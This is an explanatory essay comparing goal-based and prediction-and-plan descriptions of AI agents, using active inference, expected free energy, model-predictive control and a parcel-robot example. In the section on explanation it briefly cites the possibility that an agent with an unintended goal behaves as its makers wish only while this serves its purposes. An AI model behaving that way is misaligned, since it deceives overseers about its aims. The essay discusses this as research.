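# Whether AI agents are better described by goals or by predictions and plans

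## What do "goal", "prediction" and "plan" mean, and what is in dispute?

In AI research, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. People usually explain what an agent does by naming its goal. They say a chess program moves its queen because it aims to win, and a delivery robot turns left because it is taking a parcel to a house. Researchers also describe the risks of advanced AI in terms of goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines the alignment problem as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests, a definition that depends largely on what "goals" means.

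In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (April 2023), Roman Leventov wrote that he had begun to suspect that "goals" and "pursuits" are not very important, and that predictions and plans matter much more. He was replying to Nate Soares's *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), a post about AI systems that behave well in training and badly afterwards. Leventov started from active inference, a theory of agents that Karl Friston and others began in neuroscience. Jan Kulveit calls the theory very ambitious in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). An active inference agent compares several plans, each a list of predicted states and planned actions, and performs only the first step of the plan that scores best. Leventov allowed that the states along the way can be regarded as goals, but he called them "merely tentative predictions"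 that the agent may change or abandon at every step.

Leventov offered this as a suspicion and did not say what predictions and plans are more important for. His reason also concerns the states in the middle of a plan, whereas people mostly use "goal" for the state at the end. His own example is an end state, though. He takes the "happiness" in Soares's post to be a predicted future in which all people are happy. Whether he is right therefore depends a good deal on what "goal" means, and people use the word for at least four different things.

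### A robot with a parcel

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel to a house across a river. It can cross by a bridge or a tunnel.

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, whether it still holds the parcel and whether the bridge is open. An action is anything the robot can do that may alter the state, such as driving to the next junction or setting the parcel down. The robot's world model is the part that predicts which states follow from which actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model precisely, as any approximation of the environment's transition function whose error stays within some bound. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), is the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. Other researchers use "world model" to mean an internal picture of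 the present situation alone. A robot with only such a picture could locate itself on the river bank but could not predict where driving on would take it.

A prediction is a probability distribution over future states or observations, given what the agent knows and may do. The robot might assign some probability to finding the bridge open and the rest to finding it closed. A plan is a sequence of actions, each paired with the state predicted to follow it. The robot might plan to drive to the bridge (and predict being at the bridge), cross it (on the far bank), drive to the house (at the door) and put the parcel down (parcel delivered).

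An agent that makes a plan need not stick to it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) describes a common engineering scheme, model predictive control, in which the agent works out the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the resulting state. Leventov's agents also replan. To find the best sequence, an agent needs a way to rank outcomes, which a world model alone doesn't provide. In the paper's account of model predictive control, a reward function gives a number to each pair of state and action, and the agent looks for the sequence with the highest total. Because the reward function is separate from the world model, an agent can keep the model when a new task brings a new reward function, which the paper counts as an advantage of planning. In Leventov's description, the agent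 ranks plans by a quantity called free energy and chooses the plan with the lowest score.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each situation. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes its example from chess, where a policy determines the move for whatever position is on the board. A plan for one trip follows one expected course of events, while a policy also covers the afternoon on which the bridge turns out to be shut. A robot that replans at every step has a policy as well, namely to do whatever the best plan from its present state begins with. (Writers on active inference often use "policy" for a plan, which causes a fair amount of confusion.)

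### Four things called a goal

If the robot's memory holds an address and the robot chooses routes by checking whether they end there, the address is a *represented goal*, an outcome encoded inside a system that causes it to choose actions leading to that outcome. In a closely related definition, Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent from 2018 with three learned models: one for estimating the current state, one for predicting the next state from the current state and action, and one for predicting reward. At each step, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts what could follow from each, and adds up the reward expected along the way. If the reward model has learned robust representations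 of desirable outcomes, those representations are PlaNet's goals.

Leventov's claim looks doubtful for goals of this kind. PlaNet can replace one sequence of actions with another without changing its reward model, so what Ngo and colleagues call the goal is much more stable than the plan. Their definition of a goal also involves prediction, so an agent that fits it uses both goals and predictions, and we don't have to choose between them. But this argument depends on what is inside the system, and Ngo and colleagues concede that it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned. An agent may not contain a clearly defined representation of a goal.

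A *behavioural goal* is one that an observer attributes to a system because that goal fits and predicts what the system does, whatever is inside. Someone who sees the robot arrive at the same house every day, sometimes by the bridge and sometimes by the tunnel, can attribute to it the goal of delivering there without knowing how it works. The philosophical basis is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise it as the view that no observer-independent truth settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that one can only ask how well that description models it. Leventov's argument has little bearing on behavioural goals because it is about how an agent works inside. An agent that runs entirely on predictions and plans may still behave in a way that a goal describes very well.

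Behavioural goals are hard to identify because the same behaviour fits many of them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a mouse that runs towards cheese. The mouse may want this piece or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. More generally, Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to distinguish a system directed at a situation described by *n* propositions from a system directed at the same situation with one more proposition added. The parcel robot may be aiming at the house, the front door, or the front door before dark. If it has always reached the front door before dark, its past trips fit all three goals. Rajcic and Søgaard find the same problem in attempts to infer goals from a system's internal states. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model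 fits the system it models.

Economists and decision theorists often replace the goal with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. The agent is said to maximise this number on average. Delivery at the door might get the highest number, delivery to a neighbour a lower one, and a parcel in the river the lowest. For each plan, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the plan with the highest sum. A utility function contains much more information than a goal such as a delivery address, because it also determines which risks are worth taking.

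Many agents plausibly contain no utility function. Ngo returned to the question in *On Goal-Models* (2026), observing that someone who sets out to build a great cathedral has an ideal of how the parts should fit together, but may be unable to score how far a given cathedral falls short of it. Similarly, a rocket fixed on a target keeps checking whether it is on course and correcting itself, without calculating how bad a miss in each direction would be. Ngo proposes replacing utility functions with "goal-models", which are like world models except that they represent how the agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea inchoate. It draws mainly on predictive processing, a close relative of active inference, but it keeps goals and gives up only the utility function, so an argument against utility functions does not by itself support Leventov's view.

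The remaining sense of "goal" is the *subgoal* inside a plan, such as reaching the bridge. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine a person who cares only about baking one chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa. Getting cocoa becomes a goal, but only because it helps with the cake. It also comes with conditions that the cake does not. Buying cocoa is pointless if the oven melts during the shopping trip, whereas the oven can melt without harm once the cake is done.

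Leventov's claim is most plausible here. If the bridge closes, the robot loses nothing by no longer heading for it, and a robot that kept heading for it would be defective. Richens and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair involves a long sequence of subgoals, and the robot drops all of them once it sets off to find the engineer, although its overall task has not changed. But some subgoals are harder to drop. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed an agent in a grid where a locked door blocked the path to the goal square, so it had to collect a key first. Every successful plan in that grid includes collecting the key, so replanning cannot remove that subgoal. Similarly, the parcel robot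 can do without the bridge or without the tunnel, but it has to cross the river somehow.

### What counts as explaining

Leventov calls predictions and plans more important than goals, which most naturally means that they explain more. There are at least four ways to test this, and a description may pass some tests and fail others.

One question is whether the description predicts behaviour in new situations. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. The first searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the second looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program then still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone. Describing the first program as trying to win therefore helps predict how it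 will play under the new rules, even though no game under the old rules could have distinguished it from the second. The corresponding experiment for the parcel robot is to close the bridge. If the robot's goal is to reach the house and it knows of the tunnel, it should take the tunnel. If it is following a stored list of turns, it will stop at the barrier. A description in terms of predictions and plans also predicts that the robot will take the tunnel, provided that the description includes the standard by which the robot ranks its plans.

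A second, harder test is whether a description names the causes of behaviour. A represented goal is a cause by definition, but attributing a behavioural goal makes no claim about causes, so a behavioural goal fails this test however well it predicts. Arghal and colleagues give two reasons why observation from outside is insufficient. An agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and an agent with a goal its makers never intended may behave as they wish for as long as this serves its purposes. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that researchers should question whether internal goals are the best place to look for the causes of behaviour.

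A description can also be judged by whether an engineer can use it to work out what to alter to get different behaviour. Entering a new address should send the robot to a different house by whatever route is open, while correcting its map should change the route but not the destination. If both interventions work as expected, the address and the map have different functions, and an engineer whose description omits either one will eventually alter the wrong part. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests of this type to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store goal information and keep it stable.

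The fourth test is brevity, meaning whether one description accounts for the same behaviour in fewer words than another. "It takes parcels to that house" covers the bridge, the tunnel and a ferry that nobody has built yet, whereas a list of plans grows with every new route. The test is only meaningful if there are limits on what counts as a goal. Otherwise, one could say that the table-driven program's goal is to act as the table prescribes, though stating that "goal" in full would take as many words as the table. Shah wants to exclude such cases but admits that he does not know how to do so in theory. He also warns that a short description in terms of goals may reflect ignorance of the mechanism. For example, someone who models evolution simply as optimising reproductive fitness cannot work out how long an evolutionary change should take, whereas someone who understands natural selection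 can. If the same is true of AI agents, people will rely less on descriptions in terms of goals as they learn how the agents work.

### Three claims of different strength

Leventov's remarks run together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Goals derive from something else, namely from an agent's predictions and plans.
2. Goals add nothing to a description that already contains the predictions and plans.
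3. Alignment should aim at something other than goals.

The first claim, that goals derive from plans, is modest because derived things can still be useful to describe. Traffic jams derive from the movements of individual cars, but it still helps drivers to know where the jams are. The claim fits subgoals easily, since the robot heads for the bridge only because its best plan goes that way. It is harder to apply to the standard that ranks the plans. If that standard is itself a goal, then the plans derive from the goal, and the first claim has the order of explanation backwards.

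The second claim holds only if a description in terms of predictions and plans does at least as well on all four tests, with no goal hidden in the ranking. Doubts about whether goals are objective do not establish this. Rajcic and Søgaard have such doubts, yet they say that our ability to predict complex agents depends on attributing goals to them.

Acting on the third claim would require the most from people who build AI systems, although the claim does not strictly depend on the second. Leventov wants them to align the AI's whole model of the world and of sound reasoning with that of humans, and he expects goal alignment, "even if sensible to talk about", to follow without separate work. Goals could then be real and still be the wrong thing to work on. Other arguments for a similar conclusion have little to do with prediction. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues that rational people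 do not have goals and that rational AIs should not have them, because actions are rational when they fit into practices, which are networks of actions and of standards for judging them. That argument could succeed even if active inference is a poor theory of agents. Someone who fully accepts the first claim may still think that the address is the most useful thing to check before the robot sets out.

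## How does an agent choose actions from predictions and plans?

In active inference, the theory behind Leventov's picture, an agent repeatedly observes, updates its beliefs, generates plans, scores them, turns the scores into probabilities and performs one action. Everything it knows is in its generative model, a single probability model of the likely starting states, which states follow from which actions (the world model) and which observations each state produces. The generative model also includes the agent's preferred outcomes, a distribution over observations that it expects by design and therefore acts to bring about.

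### From an observation to a set of plans

Suppose the parcel robot initially gives the bridge and the tunnel each a 0.5 probability of being open. Its camera then shows cars coming off the bridge. In the robot's model, this is four times as likely if the bridge is open as if it is closed, so by Bayes' rule the odds that the bridge is open rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The tunnel's probability stays at 0.5 because the robot has learned nothing about it.

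In larger models the exact calculation is often intractable, so the agent adjusts an approximate belief to minimise variational free energy. Rangarajan and Rao (2026) show in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* that variational free energy is never less than the surprise of the observation, −ln p(o), where p(o) is the observation's probability under the model. An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6.

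Next the robot generates two plans, one for the bridge and one for the tunnel, and runs its world model forward along each. If we assume that the parcel arrives whenever the route is open and never otherwise, the robot predicts delivery with probability 0.8 under the bridge plan and 0.5 under the tunnel plan. Neither plan allows for turning back at a barrier. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) call such plans open-loop because the later actions do not depend on the states the agent meets on the way.

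### Scoring the bridge and the tunnel

Variational free energy measures how well a belief fits an observation that the agent already has. To compare plans, the agent needs a score for observations that it has not made yet, and active inference uses expected free energy, G. For a plan π at one future moment,

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

The first term is the risk of the plan and the second is its ambiguity. A lower G is better. The symbols mean the following:

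- o is an observation (or outcome) and s is a state of the world.
- Q(o | π) is the probability that the agent gives to each outcome if it follows the plan.
- P(o) is the distribution of preferred outcomes.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For each outcome, multiply Q(o | π) by ln[Q(o | π)/P(o)], then add up the results. The total is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise.
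- P(o | s) is the probability of each observation in a given state. H is its entropy, which is zero if the state always produces the same observation and grows as the observation becomes harder to foresee.
- E is the average over the states that the agent predicts under the plan.

For a plan with many steps, Rangarajan and Rao's agent sums G over every time step up to its planning horizon. Ambiguity penalises plans that lead to places where observations reveal little. Their example is a grid of five rooms, one of which gives noisy observations. An active inference agent would rather take a longer route to its destination than cross the noisy room.

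For the parcel robot, we can set ambiguity to zero by assuming that it can always tell whether it has delivered the parcel. Let the preferred outcomes be 0.9 for "delivered" and 0.1 for "not delivered", and score only the end of each plan. The risk is then

- bridge: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.0942 + 0.1386 = 0.044
- tunnel: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.2939 + 0.8047 = 0.511

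The bridge scores better because 0.8 is closer to the preferred 0.9 than 0.5 is. The robot turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, which gives each plan a weight of e^(−γG) and divides each weight by their sum. With γ = 1, the weights are 0.957 and 0.600, so the robot picks the bridge with probability 0.957/1.557 = 0.61.

The robot would therefore take the worse route on 39% of such occasions. An inverse temperature, γ, controls how often this happens. At γ = 5 the robot would pick the bridge with probability 0.91, and at γ = 10 with probability 0.99. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) let γ go to infinity, so their agent always takes the option with the lowest G.

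Some agents choose an action without first choosing a plan. Rangarajan and Rao's agent can add up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action, then draw an action according to the totals. This can favour an action that isn't part of the best plan. For example, the robot may list two tunnel plans, each with a risk of 0.511, because two streets lead from the tunnel to the house. Heading for the tunnel then has a total probability of 0.56 and heading for the bridge has 0.44, even though the bridge plan has the best (lowest) score.

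Suppose the robot sets off for the bridge and sees a barrier at the first junction. Its probability that the bridge is open drops to 0.05. The risk of the bridge plan rises to 1.99, while that of the tunnel plan stays at 0.511. So with its original two plans and γ = 1, the robot now picks the tunnel with probability 0.82. Only its predictions have changed, not its preferred outcomes.

### Why the agent looks for information

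G also equals the average of −ln P(o) over a plan's possible outcomes, minus the information the agent expects to gain. For the bridge this is 0.545 − 0.500, and for the tunnel 1.204 − 0.693, which gives the same scores as before. The tunnel's deduction is larger because its outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, so the robot would learn more from seeing it.

Friston and colleagues (2020) illustrate the effect with a three-armed slot machine. One outer arm wins and the other loses, and the player doesn't know which. The middle arm pays nothing but reveals the winner. They argue that an active inference agent pulls the middle arm for the information, whereas an agent that compares only expected payoffs has no reason to. This is true only if the payoff-maximiser fixes its whole sequence of pulls in advance. If its second pull can depend on what the middle arm reveals, the information is worth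 having for the payoff alone. Their improved agent also plans conditionally, working out what it would believe after each possible observation and what it would do next.

Cooper and Velasquez show that, when an agent gathers observations and then commits to an answer, minimising G over several steps leads to the same choices as maximising reward plus expected information gain, with a weight of exactly 1 on the information (measured in natural-log units). They consider it an advantage that nobody has to tune this weight, but it isn't always the best one. In one of their test problems, where the penalty for a wrong answer equalled the reward for a right one, the agent gathered too much information, and a weight of 0.5 produced more reward.

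Researchers also disagree about G itself. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) notes that "expected free energy" is not strictly a correct description of it. According to Cooper and Velasquez, Millidge and colleagues showed that simply extending variational free energy into the future does not produce exploration, so G needs further justification. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) does without G and uses a single KL divergence for both perception and action.

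### What working systems do instead of listing every plan

An agent that can take four actions at each step has 4¹⁰ possible ten-step plans, or just over a million, and each further step multiplies the number by four. No agent can score every plan over a long horizon, so working systems use shortcuts.

One method is tree search, which explores possible futures as branches and concentrates on the promising ones. In *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, Fountas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) built an agent that simulates one possible future at a time, scores it, and uses the result to update its estimates for every earlier choice on that branch. It stops when one action stands out clearly or it reaches its simulation limit. In a shape-sorting task, the agent collected about as much reward as a reward-maximising agent and explored more.

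Fountas and colleagues also trained a "habitual network" to reproduce the agent's past actions. The network maps a state directly to a distribution over actions, so in the terms used here it is a policy and contains no plan. In their agent, it only guides the search that determines the final action. But they also describe it as a fast way to choose actions by itself, and an agent that relied on it in familiar situations would be acting without a plan.

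Other methods cut the number of plans. In Friston and colleagues' method, the agent follows only the branches it considers sufficiently probable. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes an agent that stops evaluating a plan once its score is much worse than the best so far, but notes that this is not enough for long horizons. Rangarajan and Rao group states into larger units, such as rooms, and let the agent plan from room to room before it works out the individual moves.

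### The same loop with an explicit cost

Model-predictive control also replans at every step, but its score is a cost that an engineer writes down. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the controller looks for the sequence of actions u₁, …, u_H that minimises

J(u) = Σ c(x_h, u_h) + c_f(x_{H+1})

Here x_h is the state at step h, which the controller predicts from the previous state and action. The function c gives the cost of each step, c_f gives the cost of the final state, and H is the number of steps the controller looks ahead. The cost function can stay the same each time the controller replans, as PlaNet's reward model does. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a version for heating and cooling homes, with a cost function that covers energy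 and comfort.

When controllers replan, they usually start the new search from the previous sequence, shifted forward by one step, according to the 2026 paper. Not every machine replans before each movement. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical drone whose planner runs about 10 times a second while its flight controller follows the current plan at about 200 steps a second, so the drone takes about twenty control steps on each plan. Leventov's agents, which may drop a plan after any single action, are an idealisation of machines like these.

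The two kinds of score can lead to different choices. If a failed delivery costs 1 and a successful one costs nothing, the expected cost is 0.2 for the bridge and 0.5 for the tunnel, so a model-predictive controller takes the bridge. If a ferry that is certain to deliver the parcel becomes available, its expected cost is zero, so the controller switches to it. For the active inference robot, however, the ferry has a risk of ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, which is worse than the bridge's 0.044, because by this measure a delivery probability of 1 is further from the preferred 0.9 than 0.8 is. To make the robot prefer the ferry, its designer would have to raise the preferred probability of delivery. At 0.99, the risk is 0.010 for the ferry and 0.429 for the bridge.

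In other cases the two methods coincide. Van de Laar, Özçelikkale and Wymeersch (2019), in *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control*, found that active inference minimises a model-predictive cost plus a surprise term, and worked out when it gives the same solution as standard control. *Learning in Hybrid Active Inference Models* (2024) shows that, for a fully observed linear system with Gaussian (bell-shaped) preferences, an active inference controller reduces to a quadratic regulator, a standard controller that penalises squared errors and effort. A designer can also derive preferences over outcomes from a reward function R, using the rule P(o) ∝ e^R(o) (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Under this rule, preferences of 0.9 for delivery and 0.1 for failure mean that the reward for delivery is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the reward for failure.

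### What the loop contains

No component of the active inference loop carries the label "goal". The agent has beliefs about the present state, a world model, a model of its observations, a set of plans, a scoring rule and a softmax rule. But it also has preferred outcomes, and the scoring rule needs them, since risk is a divergence from P(o). *Active inference for action-unaware agents* counts this distribution among the defining components of the agent and describes it as specifying the agent's preferences or goals. Fountas and colleagues filled it with the rewards of their tasks. (In a later extension, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, added intended states, which are specific end states, as a separate component.)

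Preferred outcomes affect what the agent does, whether or not they are goals under another name. Suppose the parcel robot makes the same predictions as at the start but has no preference between delivering and not delivering, so that P(o) is 0.5 for each. The risk is now 0.193 for the bridge and zero for the tunnel, and the robot picks the tunnel with probability 0.55.

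## Is a preferred outcome a goal under another name?

Suppose we keep the robot's original predictions and reverse its preferences, so that P(o) is 0.1 for "delivered" and 0.9 for "not delivered". The robot still gives the bridge plan a 0.8 chance of delivering the parcel and the tunnel plan a 0.5 chance. The risks are now

- bridge: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.664 − 0.301 = 1.363
- tunnel: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511

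The robot favours the tunnel because the tunnel plan is more likely to fail. At γ = 1 it picks the tunnel with probability 0.70, whereas with its original preferences it picked the bridge with probability 0.61. Its world model, observations and list of plans are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

The main objection to Leventov's view is that active inference, which seems to do without goals, has only moved them to P(o), where they play the same role. Leventov accepts at least part of this. In 2022 he treated "goals" and "prior preferences" as two names for one thing, and he called becoming a doctor a goal even though the agent he described chooses its plan again at every step. His 2023 remark about tentative predictions concerns the states along the way, so it is compatible with a small number of lasting goals in P(o).

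Tests of explanation support the objection. Reversing the preferences changes the robot's choice while its predictions stay fixed, and seeing a barrier changes its choice while its preferences stay fixed. Preferences and predictions are therefore separate causes, and an engineer has to know both. Someone who knew only the predictions and the list of plans couldn't tell whether the robot was trying to deliver parcels or to lose them. Goals therefore add something to such a description, unless P(o) is one of the predictions. Many proponents of active inference say that it is, because the agent "expects" its preferred outcomes.

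### Matching a distribution instead of maximising

Preferred outcomes do differ from ordinary goals in one way, which is why the robot with its original preferences ranks the bridge above a ferry that is certain to deliver. The two parts of each score show how this happens (all figures are rounded):

| Plan | Chance of delivery | Average of −ln P(o) | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.8 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
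| Tunnel | 0.5 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| Ferry | 1.0 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |

The average of −ln P(o) is an ordinary expected loss. Delivery has a loss of 0.105, failure has a loss of 2.303, and the robot weights each by its probability. If the robot minimised only this expected loss, it would take the ferry, and we could fairly describe it as maximising a utility function. The robot rejects the ferry because the result is certain, so it would learn nothing from seeing it.

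No utility function over the two outcomes gives the same ranking. If delivery is worth *u* and failure is worth *v*, a plan that delivers with probability *q* is worth *qu* + (1 − *q*)*v*. This value rises steadily with *q*, falls steadily or stays constant. An agent that prefers the bridge at 0.8 to the tunnel at 0.5 must therefore prefer the ferry to both. But the robot's risk falls until *q* reaches 0.9 and then rises, so its ideal plan would fail one time in ten.

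If we say that the robot wants to deliver the parcel, we can therefore predict its choice between the bridge and the tunnel, but we will be wrong about the ferry. A description using P(o) predicts more in this case than the ordinary goal does. We could still use the word "goal" and say that the robot's goal is a nine-in-ten chance of delivery. That is short and accurate, but people who send parcels rarely have a goal like that.

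How much this matters depends on how strong the preferences are. The ferry ranks above the bridge once the preferred probability of delivery passes about 0.924. With two outcomes, the information gain cannot exceed ln 2 (0.693), but the penalty for failure grows without limit as the preferred probability of failure approaches zero. An agent with extreme preferences will therefore rank plans much as an agent with a plain goal would. The objection holds almost exactly for that agent, but only approximately for one whose preferences allow for some failures.

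### Adding intended states

Some of the theory's developers decided that preferred outcomes were not enough to make behaviour intentional. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behaviour. A thermostat is "reactive" because it only responds to what it senses. A system is "sentient", in their technical sense, if it plans by predicting the sensory consequences of its actions, as insects might. "Intentional" behaviour also aims at a particular end state, and they suggest mammals might be capable of it.

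They call this end state an intended state. Preferred outcomes concern observations, while an intended state is a latent state, a condition of the world that the agent has to infer. For example, the parcel robot might have "seeing a signed receipt" as a preferred outcome and "the parcel is in the house" as an intended state.

To reach an intended state, the agent works backwards. It first marks every state from which one action could lead to the intended state, then every state from which one action could lead to a marked state, and so on until it has marked its current state. The number of rounds is the length of the shortest route. If the intended state is twelve steps away, the agent should avoid moving to any state from which it could not get there in eleven. It does this by adding a large penalty, H, to actions that lead to such states, and then applying the softmax rule to G + H. The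 backward search takes little computation because it only checks whether each move is possible, not its exact probability.

Friston and colleagues tested the method on the video game Pong, imitating a 2022 experiment in which neurons in a dish controlled the paddle and received unpredictable stimulation when they missed the ball. The simulated agent saw a 5-by-6 board and had no initial model of how the ball or paddle affected its sensory input. Whenever it missed, all 30 of its sensory channels received random input. It gradually learned that misses led to ambiguous states, which raise expected free energy, so it began to avoid missing. Within about two minutes of simulated time, it produced rallies of up to seven hits.

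This result is good evidence for a version of Leventov's view. An observer would have said that the agent wanted to hit the ball, yet Friston and colleagues explain its play by the avoidance of ambiguity, without any reward for a hit. The agent had a behavioural goal without the corresponding represented goal. However, the experimenters had arranged for noise to follow a miss. If it had followed every hit instead, the same agent would presumably have learned to miss. The agent's scoring rule and the experimenters' choice together determined which outcome it pursued, as a goal normally would.

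The agent did worse on a board 8 squares wide and 4 high, where the ball travelled further sideways and came back sooner, and its rallies never exceeded four hits. When Friston and colleagues set the states in which the paddle hits the ball as intended states, the agent managed rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently after about three minutes.

The backward search gave the agent both an end state and many more steps of foresight, so the comparison doesn't establish that the agent needed a goal. Friston and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to shallow planning, since the agent could avoid an ambiguous state only when it was imminent. Separating the two effects would require an agent that looks equally far ahead but has no intended states. Friston and colleagues also remark that an agent with a preference only about the final state needs deep planning to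 behave intentionally, which suggests that planning depth could explain much of the difference.

Their second test shows the same problem more clearly. In a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, an agent had to rearrange four balls on three towers to match a target arrangement. Both agents had the target, one as a preferred outcome and the other as an intended state. Both evaluated expected free energy only one move ahead, but the agent with the intended state could also search backwards through as many as 64 moves. Friston and colleagues gave both agents the same 100 problems and allowed twelve moves for each. The agent with the preferred outcome solved only the problems that needed up to four moves, while the other solved all 100, including some that needed eight or more.

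The first agent could make progress because some arrangements looked more like the target than others. This resemblance is a poor guide when the solution first requires moves that reduce it. So the experiment supports searching backwards from a target, but provides little evidence about whether an agent should have a target.

The maze experiment is more informative about how goals and preferences differ. The agent could see only whether the square it stood on was white or black. It spent 256 steps exploring and visited every location before returning to any. Friston and colleagues then gave it a location as its intended state, along with a preference for white squares. When the preference was mild (log odds of 1), the agent took a short cut across a black square, but when it was strong (log odds of 4), the agent took a route of about 20 steps that avoided black squares.

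The destination was the same on both trips, and only the route changed with the preference. In this extended theory, the agent therefore has an explicit goal, and P(o) constrains how it gets there. This resembles model-predictive control, which penalises the steps and the final state separately. Model-predictive control already includes goals, so the maze result does not depend on anything special about active inference. The result does count against the claim that goals derive from plans, because the agent needs the end state before it can work out which actions to penalise.

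### Can one prediction be both a belief and a desire?

Someone who wants to explain agents by predictions alone can accept these results and still insist that a preferred outcome is a prediction. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long argued about this, usually in terms of belief and desire. The Humean theory of motivation, discussed in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024), holds that explaining an action takes both a belief and a desire, that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and that desires do not reduce to beliefs.

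Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit": a belief should change to match the world, whereas a desire should lead the agent to change the world. If a delivery robot's map shows a closed bridge as open, the robot should correct the map. If the robot wants a parcel to be at a house and the parcel is in the depot, it should move the parcel.

Critics press the point with the dark-room problem. If an agent acts only to make its predictions come true, it could shut itself in a dark room, predict darkness and never be wrong. *The Problems with Prediction* (2017) treats this as several related concerns rather than a single argument. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, considers the problem serious and argues that the solutions offered by predictive theories of the brain are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. The free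 energy principle, on which any system that persists will appear to minimise surprise, might avoid the problem, but only as an idealised model that is literally false. He is more optimistic about real systems, which he thinks may embody motivation in many ways consistent with such principles.

The depot is the parcel robot's dark room. If "stay here" is one of its available plans, the robot can predict with certainty that this plan will not deliver the parcel. With the original preferences, the risk of staying is ln(1/0.1) = 2.303, much higher than the risk of either route, so the robot sets off. With the reversed preferences, the risk of staying is ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, lower than the risk of either route, so the robot will probably stay. Its ability to predict is the same in both cases, so whether it leaves the depot depends on its preferences, P(o).

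A common reply is that living things have "optimistic" expectations. A hungry animal in a dark room keeps expecting a full stomach, and it can remove the prediction error only by leaving to eat. The philosopher Andy Clark goes further and, as Junker and colleagues explain his position, treats a desire as a counterfactual prediction of what the agent would observe if it acted. The agent predicts that it is already in the desired state, which produces an error, and it removes the error by reaching that state. How strongly the prediction motivates the agent depends on the weight, or "precision", that the agent gives it.

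Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that a single state cannot play both roles at the same time. Suppose your hand is by your side and you want it to hold a mug. A prediction that your hand is already holding the mug can drive the movement only if the prediction outweighs what you see and feel. But precision is zero-sum in these theories, so giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. You would have to stop perceiving where your hand was until it reached the mug. But people monitor their movements and correct them on the way, for example when something unexpected disturbs their reach. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) repeats the objection and concludes that it casts doubt on the single-prediction account.

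The robot at the barrier needs one number, 0.05, for the chance that the bridge is open, and another, 0.9, for its preferred probability of delivery. If it used a single number for both, updating that number would erase its preference for delivery, and not updating it would make the robot drive into the barrier.

Yon and colleagues also cite clinical cases in which what people expect differs from what they want. Some people with a drug addiction expect no pleasure from the drug but still feel compelled to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do something that they believe will have no effect. This evidence comes from human psychology and does not settle how to build an AI system, but it shows that the distinction between expecting and wanting is useful outside philosophy.

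Defenders of a single state continue to reply. *Born to act* (2025) argues that the brain has no direct access to the outside world, so it can only desire an internal state, the one with the least free energy. To reach that state, the organism must be in conditions typical of its kind. These conditions make up its "first priors", and all its other predicted states are subordinate to them. Desire can then be a prediction, with value expressed as a preference. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) also hold that the predictions that motivate action are those that take priority over others.

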